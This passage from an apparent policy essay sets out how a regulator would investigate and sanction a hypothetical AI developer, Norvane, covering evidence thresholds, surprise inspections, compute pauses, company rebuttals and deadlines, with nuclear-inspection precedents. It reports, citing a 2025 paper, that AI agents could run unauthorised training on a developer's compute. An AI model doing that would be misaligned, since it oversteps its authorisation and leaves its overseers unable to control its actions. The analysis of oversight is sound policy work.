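The regulator can make relocation less attractive by requiring Norvane to report the research of its affiliates and contractors as its own. Norvane could also relabel a project without moving it, and the regulator would have to catch that through transcripts and witnesses.

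### How much proof each step needs

The regulator doesn't have to wait for certainty before doing anything. It can take a step once the expected harm of holding back exceeds the expected harm of acting wrongly. If F is the harm of acting against an innocent company and M is the harm of failing to act against a guilty one, that happens when:

probability of a violation > F / (F + M)

The values below are invented, and only the ratio of F to M matters within each row.

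| Step | F | M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Two-week pause of the suspected jobs | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Fine | 4 | 1 | 80% |

An innocent company loses only some staff time to a closer inspection, so weak evidence should be enough to justify one. Scher argues that even lie detector results, though unreliable, could prompt further investigation. American law is already fairly permissive about inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required workplace inspectors to get a warrant if an employer refused them entry, but they could get one by showing that they had chosen the employer under a neutral plan.

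If closer inspections look like accusations, the regulator may stop ordering them. Kelley writes that the IAEA has avoided demanding special inspections for about 50 years because a demand could start a diplomatic crisis, and that it has in effect forfeited its right to them. It arranges informal "transparency visits" instead. An AI regulator could prevent this problem by making some surprise inspections at random, so that an inspection wouldn't imply suspicion.

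The harm of a pause depends on how much compute it stops. Norvane spends $20 billion a year on compute, so idling all of it for two weeks would waste about $770 million. Stopping only the 4,400 suspected chips would waste about $3 million. A narrow pause is therefore defensible on weaker evidence than a general one.

The regulator loses little by gathering more evidence before imposing a fine. US agencies often need to show only that a violation is more likely than not, the standard the Supreme Court accepted for the Securities and Exchange Commission's disciplinary cases in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). On that standard, 69 percent would nominally be enough, but a court would be right to distrust a figure that came from multiplying an inspector's guesses. The odds are best used to decide where to look, and a finding should identify the act: which model ran which jobs, on what dates, and whose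 approval was missing. Imprisoning an executive would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A wrong public accusation could cost a listed company more than the fine, and it would make every developer less willing to cooperate. The regulator can limit this harm by keeping inspections and short pauses confidential. A missed violation can be worse, but no monitoring system detects every violation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) notes that the organisation monitoring the nuclear test ban aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 percent of the time.

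### The company's right to answer

Norvane should see the evidence and reply before any final finding. The EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to be heard before imposing a fine. Letting the developer reply is fair, and it also produces evidence. If Norvane blames the server move, investigators can check a backup of the old server, which should contain the original approval times. If the backup confirms the explanation, it largely accounts for two of the three signs. If Norvane has deleted the backup, the explanation becomes harder to believe.

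The regulator can show Norvane the job number and dates without revealing that an engineer reported them. If the only evidence is what one identifiable person saw, the regulator may have to find a second source or give up the fine.

Norvane might also reply that its agents ran the training without authorisation. Clymer, Duan and colleagues warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that agents could use a developer's compute for unauthorised research. That would make the executives less culpable, but the prohibited training would still have happened and the regulator would still need to stop it. A duty to register research plans in advance would leave the company fewer other excuses. Scher points out that prohibited research could then happen only if the authority misclassified a plan or the company bypassed registration.

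An innocent company may be unable to produce complete records. South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons and most of the paperwork before it invited the IAEA in. Kelley, who took part, describes how a few experts still resolved the questions about the weapons through cooperative visits and analysis. Missing logs should therefore count against Norvane but not settle the case.

### Deadlines measured in days

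Western governments took 15 months to get from Pasechnik's defection to a first visit, and lack of evidence was only part of the reason. Hoffman notes that President Bush didn't raise the matter with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December 1989, when they had Germany's future and other urgent business to discuss. A government could be just as reluctant to confront a developer it considered vital to the economy.

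Taking 15 months would be far too slow here. The share of Norvane's experiments that agents designed rose from 35 to 60 percent in one quarter. Clymer and colleagues think AI agents might one day improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities within a year, though they are very uncertain. They suggest that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

Under one possible timetable, the regulator would secure copies of the logs within a day of a credible tip and inspect within a week. Norvane would get three days to answer specific questions. The regulator could then pause the suspected jobs for two weeks and would have to justify any extension to a judge. A final finding would be due within 60 days.

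There is precedent for acting before a full hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the owner could get a decision on temporary relief within five days.

A pause should stop the work but preserve what has already been done. Kelley's first lesson from the nuclear inspections is not to destroy evidence before someone has analysed it thoroughly. If the regulator ordered Norvane to delete the unapproved model at once, it would lose the best evidence of how the model was made.
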